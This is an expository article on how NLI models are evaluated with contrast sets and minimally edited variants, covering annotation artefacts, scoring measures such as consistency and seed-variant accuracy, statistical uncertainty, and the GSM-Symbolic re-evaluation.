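# Contrast sets and minimally edited variants as tests of natural language inference models, and how drops in accuracy on them are read

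## Natural language inference and the argument from a drop in accuracy

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. The labels are based on ordinary judgement rather than formal logic, so a premise entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. Older work calls the task recognising textual entailment.

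Researchers use NLI to measure how well computer models understand language, since the right answer can depend on almost anything in a sentence, such as a quantifier, a tense or the referent of a pronoun. By 2019 the scores were high. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that RoBERTa, a pretrained language model further trained on NLI problems, answered about 93 percent of one standard test set correctly and 91 percent of another. Small edits to existing problems often lowered such scores. The original problem is called the seed and the edited copy a variant. The drop is the accuracy on the seeds minus the accuracy on the variants. Many researchers read a drop as a sign that the model has learned something narrower than the task, but that reading needs an argument, which depends on how people originally wrote the problems.

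### SNLI and MNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. The instructions to the people who wrote the hypotheses include an example of each of the three labels, all with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

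- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise does not settle it.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

The contradiction label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Two dogs could run through a field while other pets sit on a couch, so those sentences contradict each other only under that convention. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same boat and neutral if they refer to different boats. They chose photo captions as premises partly because a caption ties both sentences to one scene.

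About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. For each photo, a worker saw only the caption and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The three labels are therefore almost equally common, and a system that always gives the same answer scores about a third. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without knowing the first one. A pair kept a label if at least three of the five people agreed on it, which happened 98 percent of the time. Individual judgements matched the majority 89 percent of the time.

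Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and another 10,000 for development (tuning a model before the final test). All 20,000 pairs went through the second round of labelling, and no caption appears in more than one part of the corpus.

SNLI's premises are captions, which describe visible scenes in short sentences, so the corpus contains little about belief, time or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) to cover a wider range of language. Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The 387 people who wrote the hypotheses were given nearly the same instructions as SNLI's writers. For each premise, they wrote one sentence that was definitely correct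 about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

The test and development sets each contain 2,000 randomly chosen pairs per genre. Only five of the ten genres occur in the training data. Test problems from these five form the "matched" set, and those from the other five form the "mismatched" set, which measures how accurate a model is on unfamiliar kinds of text. The matched set and the SNLI test set are in-distribution tests because their problems come from the same process as the training problems.

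### Annotation artefacts

A worker who has to write hundreds of false captions will find a shortcut, such as writing "the man is sleeping" for most photos of a man, because sleeping contradicts almost any activity. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, called the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. Words like "nobody", "no" and "never" are strong signs of a contradiction, though each occurs in only a small share of the hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words like "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones often add a purpose or an adjective that the premise does not mention. In SNLI, 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median for neutral ones is nine. Some of these habits may come from the task instructions, whose example of an entailed caption contains both "animals"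 and "outdoors".

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, called a hypothesis-only baseline, to measure how much the artefacts reveal the label. Without the premise, it should do no better than a constant answer, which scores 34 percent on SNLI and 35 percent on MNLI. It scored 67.0 percent on SNLI, 53.9 percent on matched MNLI and 52.3 percent on mismatched MNLI. In the same year, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported that a neural network scored 69.0 percent on SNLI and about 55 percent on the two MNLI development sets. The network beat the constant answer on six of ten datasets. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets with freely written hypotheses, but the network also beat the constant answer by 21 points on a dataset that a program had converted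 from another task.

An in-distribution test set cannot expose a model that exploits these patterns, because the same people wrote the training and test problems in the same way. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" hardly ever occur in an entailed hypothesis in either the training set or the test set of SNLI. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping" will therefore seldom get a test problem wrong as a result. Each caption appears in only one part of the corpus, so a model cannot recognise a test premise from training, but the writers' habits appear in every part. The mismatched genres of MNLI do not help much either. Their premises are new, but the writers' instructions were much the same, and the hypothesis-only classifier lost less than two points.

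To test whether models exploit these patterns, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test problems into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models that read both sentences scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part. The researchers concluded that the models rely heavily on these artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if the "easy" problems were also easier to solve from both sentences together.

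Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the point more directly. They picked SNLI problems that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, and rewrote only the premise so that the label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise the girl was in a green field, and in the new one she was in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and get nearly all of these problems wrong. RoBERTa got 73 percent of the 300 rewritten problems right on average, against 91 percent on the ordinary test set, but only 42 percent of the 50 problems where the label changed from neutral to entailment. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks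 and datasets and found that models given the full input may still rely on cues in only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

A low hypothesis-only score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made a version of SNLI in which every hypothesis occurs three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the correct label. No hypothesis-only model can beat chance on it, but a model that receives the premise can score 100 percent by copying the label. They found a milder case in the real SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, and it solved 15 percent of the problems that had counted as hard.

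Recent work still uses the hypothesis-only check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21 to 29 percent, below the 33 percent of random guessing, and takes this as evidence that simple artefacts are absent. Having language models write the hypotheses does not remove artefacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the SNLI instructions. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86 to 96 percent accuracy on the hypotheses these models wrote, compared with 72 percent on the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the pairs that GPT-4 wrote.

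Large language models that answer NLI questions from a prompt, without fine-tuning on SNLI or MNLI, can also benefit from artefacts. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them on 148 new problems written to avoid the best-known cues, and every model scored between 93 and 98 percent. Models that do well on a dataset full of artefacts may therefore still be able to do natural language inference.

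### One seed and three edits

Edited problems can help overcome the limits of the test set, but what they test depends on the edit. The seed below comes from the SNLI development set, and the three variants are made up for illustration. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping". Proebsting and Poliak found that 84 percent of the SNLI training hypotheses with this word are contradictions, so this would be a reasonable guess in SNLI.

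| Edit | Premise | Hypothesis | Label | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the seed) | A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man is sleeping. | Contradiction | Right |
| Label-changing edit | A man sleeps beside the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man is sleeping. | Entailment | Wrong |
| Label-preserving paraphrase | A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man is taking a nap. | Contradiction | Depends on other cues |
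| Same word swapped in both sentences | A tourist inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The tourist is sleeping. | Contradiction | Right |

The model gets the label-changing edit wrong because the edit keeps the cue but changes the correct answer. The paraphrase removes the cue, so the model's answer is hard to predict. The model might have learned another association with "nap", or it might guess. It would probably still label a different paraphrase, "The man is asleep", correctly, since "asleep" marks contradictions in SNLI almost as reliably as "sleeping" does.

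The swap leaves the cue in place, so the model passes without using the premise. This makes the test a poor way to find this artefact. But if a model fails on swapped variants, a missing cue of this kind can't be the reason. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, built a test from such swaps for this reason.

A fault that helps a model on one kind of variant can also hurt it on another. For seeds it answered correctly, a model that always repeats its answer to the seed gets every label-preserving variant right and every label-changing variant wrong. A model that reacts to every change of wording may catch many label changes but misclassify harmless paraphrases.

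### Contrast sets and adversarial examples

A contrast set is a small group of close variants of one original example, most of them edited so that the label changes. Gardner and colleagues, who proposed the term, want a dataset's creators to write these variants by hand, guided by what the dataset is supposed to test. The creators should not check their edits against a model while writing, since that would steer them towards that model's peculiarities.

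An adversarial example is an input chosen because it fools a particular model. In the older sense of the term, the correct answer also stays the same, which is why Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples and contrast sets almost opposite methods. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting sentences to the passages of a question-answering test without changing the correct answers. The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75 to 36 percent.

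Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie and colleagues' dataset, shows how selecting problems that a model gets wrong affects scores. Each writer received a passage and a label and tried to write a hypothesis that the model would misjudge. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's prediction and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. The test set includes only problems that the model got wrong and whose labels other people confirmed. The first round used BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, so BERT's accuracy on that round's test set is zero by design. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets as BERT, scored 47.6 percent on the same problems.

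BERT made confirmed errors on only 18 percent of the hypotheses in that round, even with people trying to fool it, so its score of zero doesn't estimate how often it goes wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that any imperfect model could be given a test made up entirely of its own errors, and that this kind of selection can remove the parts of a task that the model already handles well. Nie and colleagues partly answer this objection. In the later rounds they drew at random on several RoBERTa models instead of using a single one, and accuracy still fell below chance, so the writers had found weaknesses that the whole group shared.

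A model could in principle get everything right on a contrast set, because the set's construction does not guarantee a low score. In practice, though, models can have some influence on how the set is built. Gardner and colleagues allow looking at a model's answers to a handful of early edits, and they accept that contrast sets written long after a dataset came out may be biased by the models of the day. Srikanth and Rudinger used models to choose their seeds, but not their edits.

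### The argument

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a set of seeds and 75 percent on their variants. An argument from this 15-point drop to a conclusion about the model needs five premises (in the logical sense, not the NLI sense).

1. The variants need the same ability as the seeds. This fails if an edit brings in a skill that the seed did not call for, such as arithmetic.
2. The labels of the variants are right. This fails if an edit changes the answer and nobody notices. Zgreabăn and colleagues give the example "two poodles and a boy swim", which entails "only one boy swims" until "dog" replaces "boy" in both sentences.
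3. The variants are no harder than the seeds in other ways. This fails if they are longer, clumsier or full of rarer words.
4. The model had the chance to learn what the variants need. This fails if the training data contained next to nothing of the kind.
5. The difference between the two scores is real. This fails if there are too few variants to rule out luck, or if the two scores do not count the same thing.

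The argument's conclusion is that the model generalises poorly, meaning that what it learned from the training problems does not carry over to new problems that require the same ability.

Bowman and Dahl similarly say that any benchmark should test the intended ability, have reliable labels and contain enough examples. Their figures show how many examples the fifth premise can require. A few thousand test problems are usually enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80 to 81 percent, but detecting a rise from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many.

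If one of the five premises fails, the model may still generalise badly, but the drop in accuracy alone no longer shows that it does.

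## How the scores are computed and what arithmetic alone can produce

There are four common ways to score a model on edited problems, and they can give very different results for the same answers. The drop and the share of performance retained compare average accuracies. Contrast consistency and seed-variant accuracy count a group of problems as correct only if the model gets all or most of them right. A strict group score can be well below the accuracy on the seeds even if the model is just as accurate on the variants.

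### The drop and the share of performance retained

The drop is accuracy on the seeds minus accuracy on the variants, and it doesn't account for how far accuracy could have fallen. A model that guesses at random gets about a third of three-label problems right and about half of two-label problems. Some NLI datasets have only two labels because they merge neutral and contradiction.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore report R, the share of its above-chance performance that a model retains:

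R = 100 × (edited − chance) / (clean − chance)

"Clean" is the accuracy on the unedited problems, "edited" is the accuracy on the edited ones, and chance is 1/k for k labels. An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means a fall to chance. For a fall from 90 to 80 percent:

- With three labels, R = 100 × (80 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3) = 82.
- With two labels, R = 100 × (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 75.

The two measures can also rank models differently. A three-label model that falls from 60 to 52 percent has a smaller drop (8 points) than one that falls from 90 to 80, but its R is only 70.

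The value for chance needs care if the labels are not equally common. In the variants that Zgreabăn and colleagues made from SNLI, 49 percent of the problems are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 49 percent. If chance is set at 49 rather than 33.3, a fall from 90 to 80 gives an R of 76 instead of 82.

Accuracy can also fall because the edits push a model towards one answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all nouns from MNLI problems, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of them, compared with 52 percent of the intact problems. To correct for this, they subtracted each label's average score over all problems edited in the same way from its score on each problem, and chose the label with the highest result. This removes a constant preference for one label without using the right answers. It raised the model's R from 22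 to 49, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the shift towards one answer. The correction requires the model's label scores, which some commercial systems don't provide.

The choice of seeds can also create a drop. A model might get 90 percent of seeds and 90 percent of variants right, with unrelated errors on the two. If researchers keep only the seeds it answered correctly, its seed accuracy becomes 100 percent while its variant accuracy stays at 90. This creates a 10-point drop even though the variants are no harder for the model than the original seeds.

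### Contrast consistency

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every member correctly. Gardner and colleagues count the seed as a member for consistency but exclude it from accuracy on the contrast sets, so the two figures are not computed over the same problems.

The accuracies on seeds and variants limit what the consistency can be. Suppose that every set consists of one seed and one variant, that the model gets a share *a* of the seeds and a share *b* of the variants right, and that *c* is its consistency. Adding *a* and *b* counts the fully correct sets twice, so the share of sets with at least one right answer is a + b − c. This share cannot exceed 1, which means that c is at least a + b − 1. A fully correct set contains both a right seed and a right variant, so c cannot exceed the smaller of the two accuracies:

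a + b − 1 ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

If errors on seeds and variants are independent of each other, c equals a × b.

PERSPECTRUM, one of Gardner and colleagues' datasets, has this form. Each problem pairs a claim with an argument, and the model decides whether the argument is for or against the claim. The researchers changed the label in 217 problems by reversing the claim, for example from "Should we live in space?" to "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?" RoBERTa scored 90.3 percent on the original test set and 85.7 percent on the edited problems.

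| Consistency on PERSPECTRUM | Percent |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible value (90.3 + 85.7 − 100) | 76.0 |
| Value if errors are independent (0.903 × 0.857) | 77.4 |
| Observed value | 78.8 |
| Highest possible value | 85.7 |

These limits assume that the 90.3 percent accuracy also holds for the 217 seeds, which may be only part of the original test set. If it does, the drop from 90.3 percent accuracy to 78.8 percent consistency overstates the effect of the edits. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points to 85.7 percent, and consistency could not have been higher than that even if the errors on the seeds and on the edited versions had overlapped as much as possible. The observed consistency is close to what two unrelated sets of errors would produce.

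Consistency still adds information that the averages leave out. With two labels and an edit that reverses the label, a model that gets exactly one member right has given the same answer to both. On the same assumption, this happened in 18.4 percent of the sets. The model got only the seed right in 11.5 percent and only the variant right in 6.9 percent. With the same two accuracies, the total could have been anywhere from 4.6 to 24 percent. The drop is the difference between 11.5 and 6.9, so it could be zero even if the model failed to react to the edit in many sets.

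Larger sets make consistency harder to achieve. A model that gets each problem right with 90 percent probability, independently of the others, is consistent on 81 percent of two-member sets, 59 percent of five-member sets and 35 percent of ten-member sets. Two datasets whose sets differ in size therefore can't be compared on consistency alone.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They mean that errors show a model has put the boundary between labels in the wrong place, but even perfect consistency can't show that the boundary is right everywhere, because nobody can write every possible variant of a seed.

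### Seed-variant accuracy

When each seed has dozens of variants, very few models would get every one right, so researchers count a seed as solved if the model answers at least a chosen proportion of its variants correctly. This proportion is called the correctness threshold, and seed-variant accuracy is the share of seeds solved.

Abzianidze, Zwarts and Winter (2023) introduced the measure as "pattern accuracy" in *SpaceNLI*. They started from 160 NLI problems about space, such as whether "John threw the ball into the box" entails "The ball went into the box". They replaced the people and things in each problem with placeholders, then filled them in 200 different ways. Zgreabăn and colleagues adopted the measure for MERGE, with 20 variants per seed for each word class they replaced.

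Plotted against the threshold, seed-variant accuracy forms a curve that can stay level or fall but never rise. If all seeds have the same number of variants, the average height of the curve equals the sample accuracy on the variants. The proof only takes counting. With 20 variants per seed, the thresholds that matter are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100 percent. A seed with *k* right variants counts as solved at exactly *k* of these 20 thresholds. Averaged over the thresholds, it therefore contributes k/20, which is also the share of its variants that the model got right. For N seeds with m variants each, where A(t) is the seed-variant accuracy at threshold t and kᵢ is the number of right variants of seed i:

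[A(1/m) + A(2/m) + … + A(1)] / m = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / (N × m) = sample accuracy

If some seeds have more variants than others, the average height of the curve is instead the accuracy with every seed weighted equally.

Now suppose a model is exactly as accurate on the variants as on the seeds. The average height of the curve then equals the seed accuracy. Because the curve never rises, it must start above the seed accuracy and end below it, unless it is flat. It is flat only if, for each seed, the model gets either all of the variants right or none of them.

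Zgreabăn and colleagues expect the seed-variant accuracy of a model that generalises well to stay close to its accuracy on the seeds. They report the threshold at which the two are equal, and treat a threshold of 100 percent as perfect generalisation. But a model with no drop in accuracy will still fall short of 100 percent if it gets even one seed partly right.

Three hypothetical models show how much the curve can vary. Each model gets 90 percent of the seeds and 90 percent of the variants right, and each seed has 20 variants. No paper reports these figures, which follow from the definitions alone.

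- The all-or-nothing model gets every variant right for 90 percent of the seeds and every variant wrong for the rest.
- The independent-errors model has a 90 percent chance of getting any given variant right, whichever seed it comes from.
- The mixed model gets all variants right for 86 percent of the seeds, half of them for 8 percent, and none for 6 percent.

| Correctness threshold | All-or-nothing | Independent errors | Mixed |
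|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 100.0% | 94% |
| 55% | 90% | 100.0% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 95.7% | 86% |
| 85% | 90% | 86.7% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 67.7% | 86% |
| 95% | 90% | 39.2% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% | 12.2% | 86% |
| Average over all 20 thresholds | 90% | 90% | 90% |

None of the three models loses accuracy on the variants, but at a threshold of 100 percent their scores range from 12 to 90 percent. The mixed model falls below its seed accuracy as soon as the threshold passes 50 percent, roughly where most of the curves in MERGE do. Yet it solves all 20 variants of 86 percent of the seeds. Zgreabăn and colleagues found that the gap between seed-variant accuracy and seed accuracy was statistically significant at thresholds of 60 percent and above. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the mixed model would show the same gap without having lost any accuracy.

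The curve is more useful for showing how a model's errors are spread. Abzianidze and colleagues tested two versions of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on different NLI data. One had a sample accuracy of 59.6 percent and got all 200 variants right for 37.5 percent of the patterns. The other was more accurate, at 66.5 percent, but got only 33.8 percent of the patterns completely right. On the remaining patterns, the first model must have averaged about 35 percent and the second about 49 percent. The second model's advantage therefore came entirely from patterns it got partly right.

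### Should a competent model be consistent?

Supporters of seed-variant accuracy reply that replacing "girl" with "boy" in both sentences does not change the reasoning. A model that has learned the reasoning should get both versions right, so its curve should be nearly flat. On this view, a model with independent errors is a bad model, and its steep curve is evidence of a weakness that cannot be seen from its 90 percent accuracy. Abzianidze and colleagues argue similarly when they call their measure stricter and more reliable than ordinary accuracy.

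The reply is right about steep curves. If a model's answer depends on a word that has no bearing on the label, something other than the intended reasoning affects the answer. But that is different from a drop in accuracy. A model needs one right answer to get credit for a seed, and twenty to get credit for its variants at a threshold of 100 percent. A fairer comparison would score one randomly chosen variant of each seed, and the expected score would be the sample accuracy. If that matches the seed accuracy, the model was probably just as inconsistent on the original test, but this couldn't be seen with only one wording of each problem.

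How much consistency to demand depends on what ability means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a test score is evidence of a capability only under an explicit theory of that capability. Sample accuracy is the right measure if ability means average performance over the natural ways of wording a problem, but a high threshold makes more sense if it means having or lacking a certain skill. However, the models of skill that Jo and Wilson take from educational testing allow for slips, which are wrong answers from someone who has every skill the question requires. With a 5 percent chance of a slip on each variant, a fully skilled test-taker would get all 20 variants right for only 36 percent of seeds, but at least 18 right for 92 percent.

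People's slips are mostly random lapses of attention, but Jo and Wilson note that AI systems' errors tend to be systematic and to depend on wording or context. A fine-tuned encoder normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, so inattention cannot explain why it fails on one wording and succeeds on another. This favours the supporters' reading, at least for such models.

Wrong labels limit how strict the threshold can usefully be. If 1 percent of the variants, scattered at random, have a wrong label, 18 percent of the seeds will have at least one among their 20 variants. A perfect model would then score only 82 percent at a threshold of 100 percent, but 98 percent at a threshold of 95 percent. Zgreabăn and colleagues checked a final sample of 300 variants and found none that changed the reasoning, but if the error rate were 1 percent, a sample of that size would still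 contain no errors about one time in twenty.

### Why variants of one seed are not independent observations

Twenty variants of a seed share its label, most of its words and much of its difficulty. A model that gets one right will probably get the next right, so the second answer adds less information than an answer to an unrelated problem. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average assumes independent answers, so it understates the uncertainty here.

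Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants per seed, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same seed, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The formula follows because each variant has m − 1 companions from the same seed, and each companion adds ρ times the variance of a single answer. Dividing the number of variants by the design effect gives the number of independent problems that would be equally informative. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, grows with the square root of the design effect.

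To illustrate the effect, suppose that three models each answer 2,000 variants, 20 for each of 100 seeds, and score 90 percent.

| Model | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent problems | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 20 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| Mixed | 0.77 | 15.6 | 129 | 2.6 points |
| Independent errors | 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.7 points |

For the all-or-nothing model, the 19 extra variants per seed don't make the accuracy estimate more precise, because the model gets a seed's variants either all right or all wrong. This agreement is also why its curve is flat. A more precise estimate would require more seeds rather than more variants of the same seeds.

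The correction is large in real tests as well. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's language models on tests whose questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the uncorrected 0.44. MGSM is closer to a test with variants because it gives each of its 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The correction raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28.

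A drop is the difference between two scores, so it has its own standard error, and the seeds often contribute most of it. With 100 seeds and an accuracy of 90 percent, the seed score alone has a standard error of 3 points, however many variants there are. When researchers compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, because this removes the variation in difficulty that both scores share. The same method works for one model on seeds and variants. For each seed, the researcher subtracts the share of its variants answered correctly from the seed score (1 or 0), then calculates the standard error of the mean difference.

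For PERSPECTRUM, again assuming that the 90.3 percent applies to the 217 seeds, the percentages correspond to 25 sets in which RoBERTa got only the seed right and 15 in which it got only the variant right. The drop of 4.6 points then has a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1 to 10 points, so the data are compatible with no drop.

Jo and Wilson estimate uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap instead of formulas. A program samples seeds at random with replacement, keeping all the variants of each seed together, and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the scores shows the uncertainty.

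### The re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic

A test of arithmetic word problems shows how much these corrections can change a conclusion. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. A variant usually has a different answer but requires the same steps. Most of the 25 language models tested did worse on the variants. The paper suggested that current language models cannot reason logically and instead repeat reasoning steps from their training data.

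The paper attracted wide attention, and ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used it as a case study of gaps in statistical analysis. In 2026 a larger re-evaluation followed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again, all of them with openly available weights and none larger than 27 billion parameters. They analysed the answers with a mixed model, a type of regression that gives each question its own level of difficulty:

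log-odds of a right answer = baseline + effect of being a variant + difficulty of the question

The last term is a random effect, so the analysis treats the 100 questions as a sample from a larger population. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers repeated the analysis on 2,000 random draws of questions, keeping each question together with all its variants.

Questions differed greatly in difficulty. Even for the language model with the least variation, the odds of a right answer on a question one standard deviation harder than average were about a ninth of the odds on an average question. Each language model got the original and its 50 variants all right or all wrong for between 10 and 56 percent of the questions. Real language models therefore fall between the all-or-nothing model and the independent-errors model.

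With question difficulty taken into account, 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. When the researchers also corrected for running 20 tests, only phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still showed one. Its accuracy fell from 60 to 39.7 percent.

A drop can be real without being statistically significant. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop of 7.1 points was not significant, while Mathstral-7B's smaller drop of 6.9 points was. With only 100 seeds, the test can easily miss drops of this size. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, which also points to a real difference. This would be extremely unlikely if each model independently had an even chance of going up or down, but the models are not 20 independent tests because they all answered the same 100 seeds. If those seeds are a little easier than their variants for any reason,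 nearly every model will show a drop.

One such reason, found by Długosz and colleagues, is that the variants tend to contain larger numbers than the original questions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each question by summing their logarithms, and included this measure in the analysis. The effect of being a variant was then no longer significant in four of the eight models. They conclude that trouble with larger numbers accounts for half of the remaining cases, and that failures of arithmetic should not count as failures of reasoning.

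That conclusion is stronger for some of the four models than for others. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds of a right answer on a variant were 0.33 times those on an original question before the adjustment and 0.59 times after it, so larger numbers may explain much of the drop. For gemma-2b, the result lost statistical significance after the adjustment, but the ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49.

An experiment with phi-2 separates arithmetic from reasoning more directly. The model's drop in accuracy remained significant after the adjustment for larger numbers. The researchers then prompted it to write a short Python program for each question, so that the computer did the calculations. With the simpler of the two prompts they used for this, phi-2 scored 63 percent on the original questions and 66.6 percent on the variants.

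## Edits written by people that change the answer

A program can swap names and numbers, but it is much harder to write one that deliberately changes a problem's label. Gardner and colleagues point out that such a program would usually need a model that can already do the task. They therefore asked researchers to write the edits for contrast sets on ten datasets, none of which is an NLI dataset. The main evidence on NLI comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), who paid crowd workers to edit SNLI problems for *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*.

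### Gaps in the data and local decision boundaries

Gardner and colleagues explain the idea with labeled points on a plane. The true boundary between the labels is complicated, but if the collected data leaves whole regions empty, a much simpler boundary can separate the remaining points. The test set has the same empty regions, so a model with the simple boundary scores well on it. The near-absence of entailed hypotheses with the word "sleeping" in SNLI is such a gap. Nobody can fill every gap in a language dataset, so the researchers pick individual test problems and fill in the small area around each one.

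They define a decision boundary as the set of all possible inputs with their correct labels, since it is hard to draw a dividing surface through a space of sentences. The local decision boundary around a seed x is then

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, ε is a small number, and y′ is the correct label of x′. A contrast set is any sample from this local boundary, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the seed's label.

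The definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance between two sentences, so in practice an expert judges whether an edit is small enough. Two teams could therefore start from the same seeds, make edits of different sizes and find different drops in accuracy.

### How the researchers wrote the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators first list the phenomena it is supposed to test, then draw seed examples from the test set and edit them with that list in mind, without a model in the loop. They advise against using crowd workers, because it is hard to explain to outsiders what a dataset is meant to capture. The edits should stay within the original range of phenomena, since they are meant to test the same abilities more thoroughly.

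Most edits change the label, but some don't. In MATRES, a dataset about the order of events, one sentence says that an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once she was picked". One variant moves this clause to the front, which leaves the order of events unchanged. Another replaces "once" with "before", which reverses it.

For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 variants. Edits for a grammar-parsing dataset took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the required change and the editor had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

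### Results on ten datasets

For each dataset, the researchers trained a model that was at or near the best available at the time on the original training data.

| Dataset | Task | Variants | Original test | Contrast sets | Drop | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
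| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
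| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |

The much-quoted drop of about 25 points is in F1 on DROP, a reading test, not in accuracy on NLI. F1, which Quoref also uses, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The two tasks closest to NLI are PERSPECTRUM and BoolQ, which both pair one text with another and have two possible answers. Scores fall by 15.0 points on BoolQ and by 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

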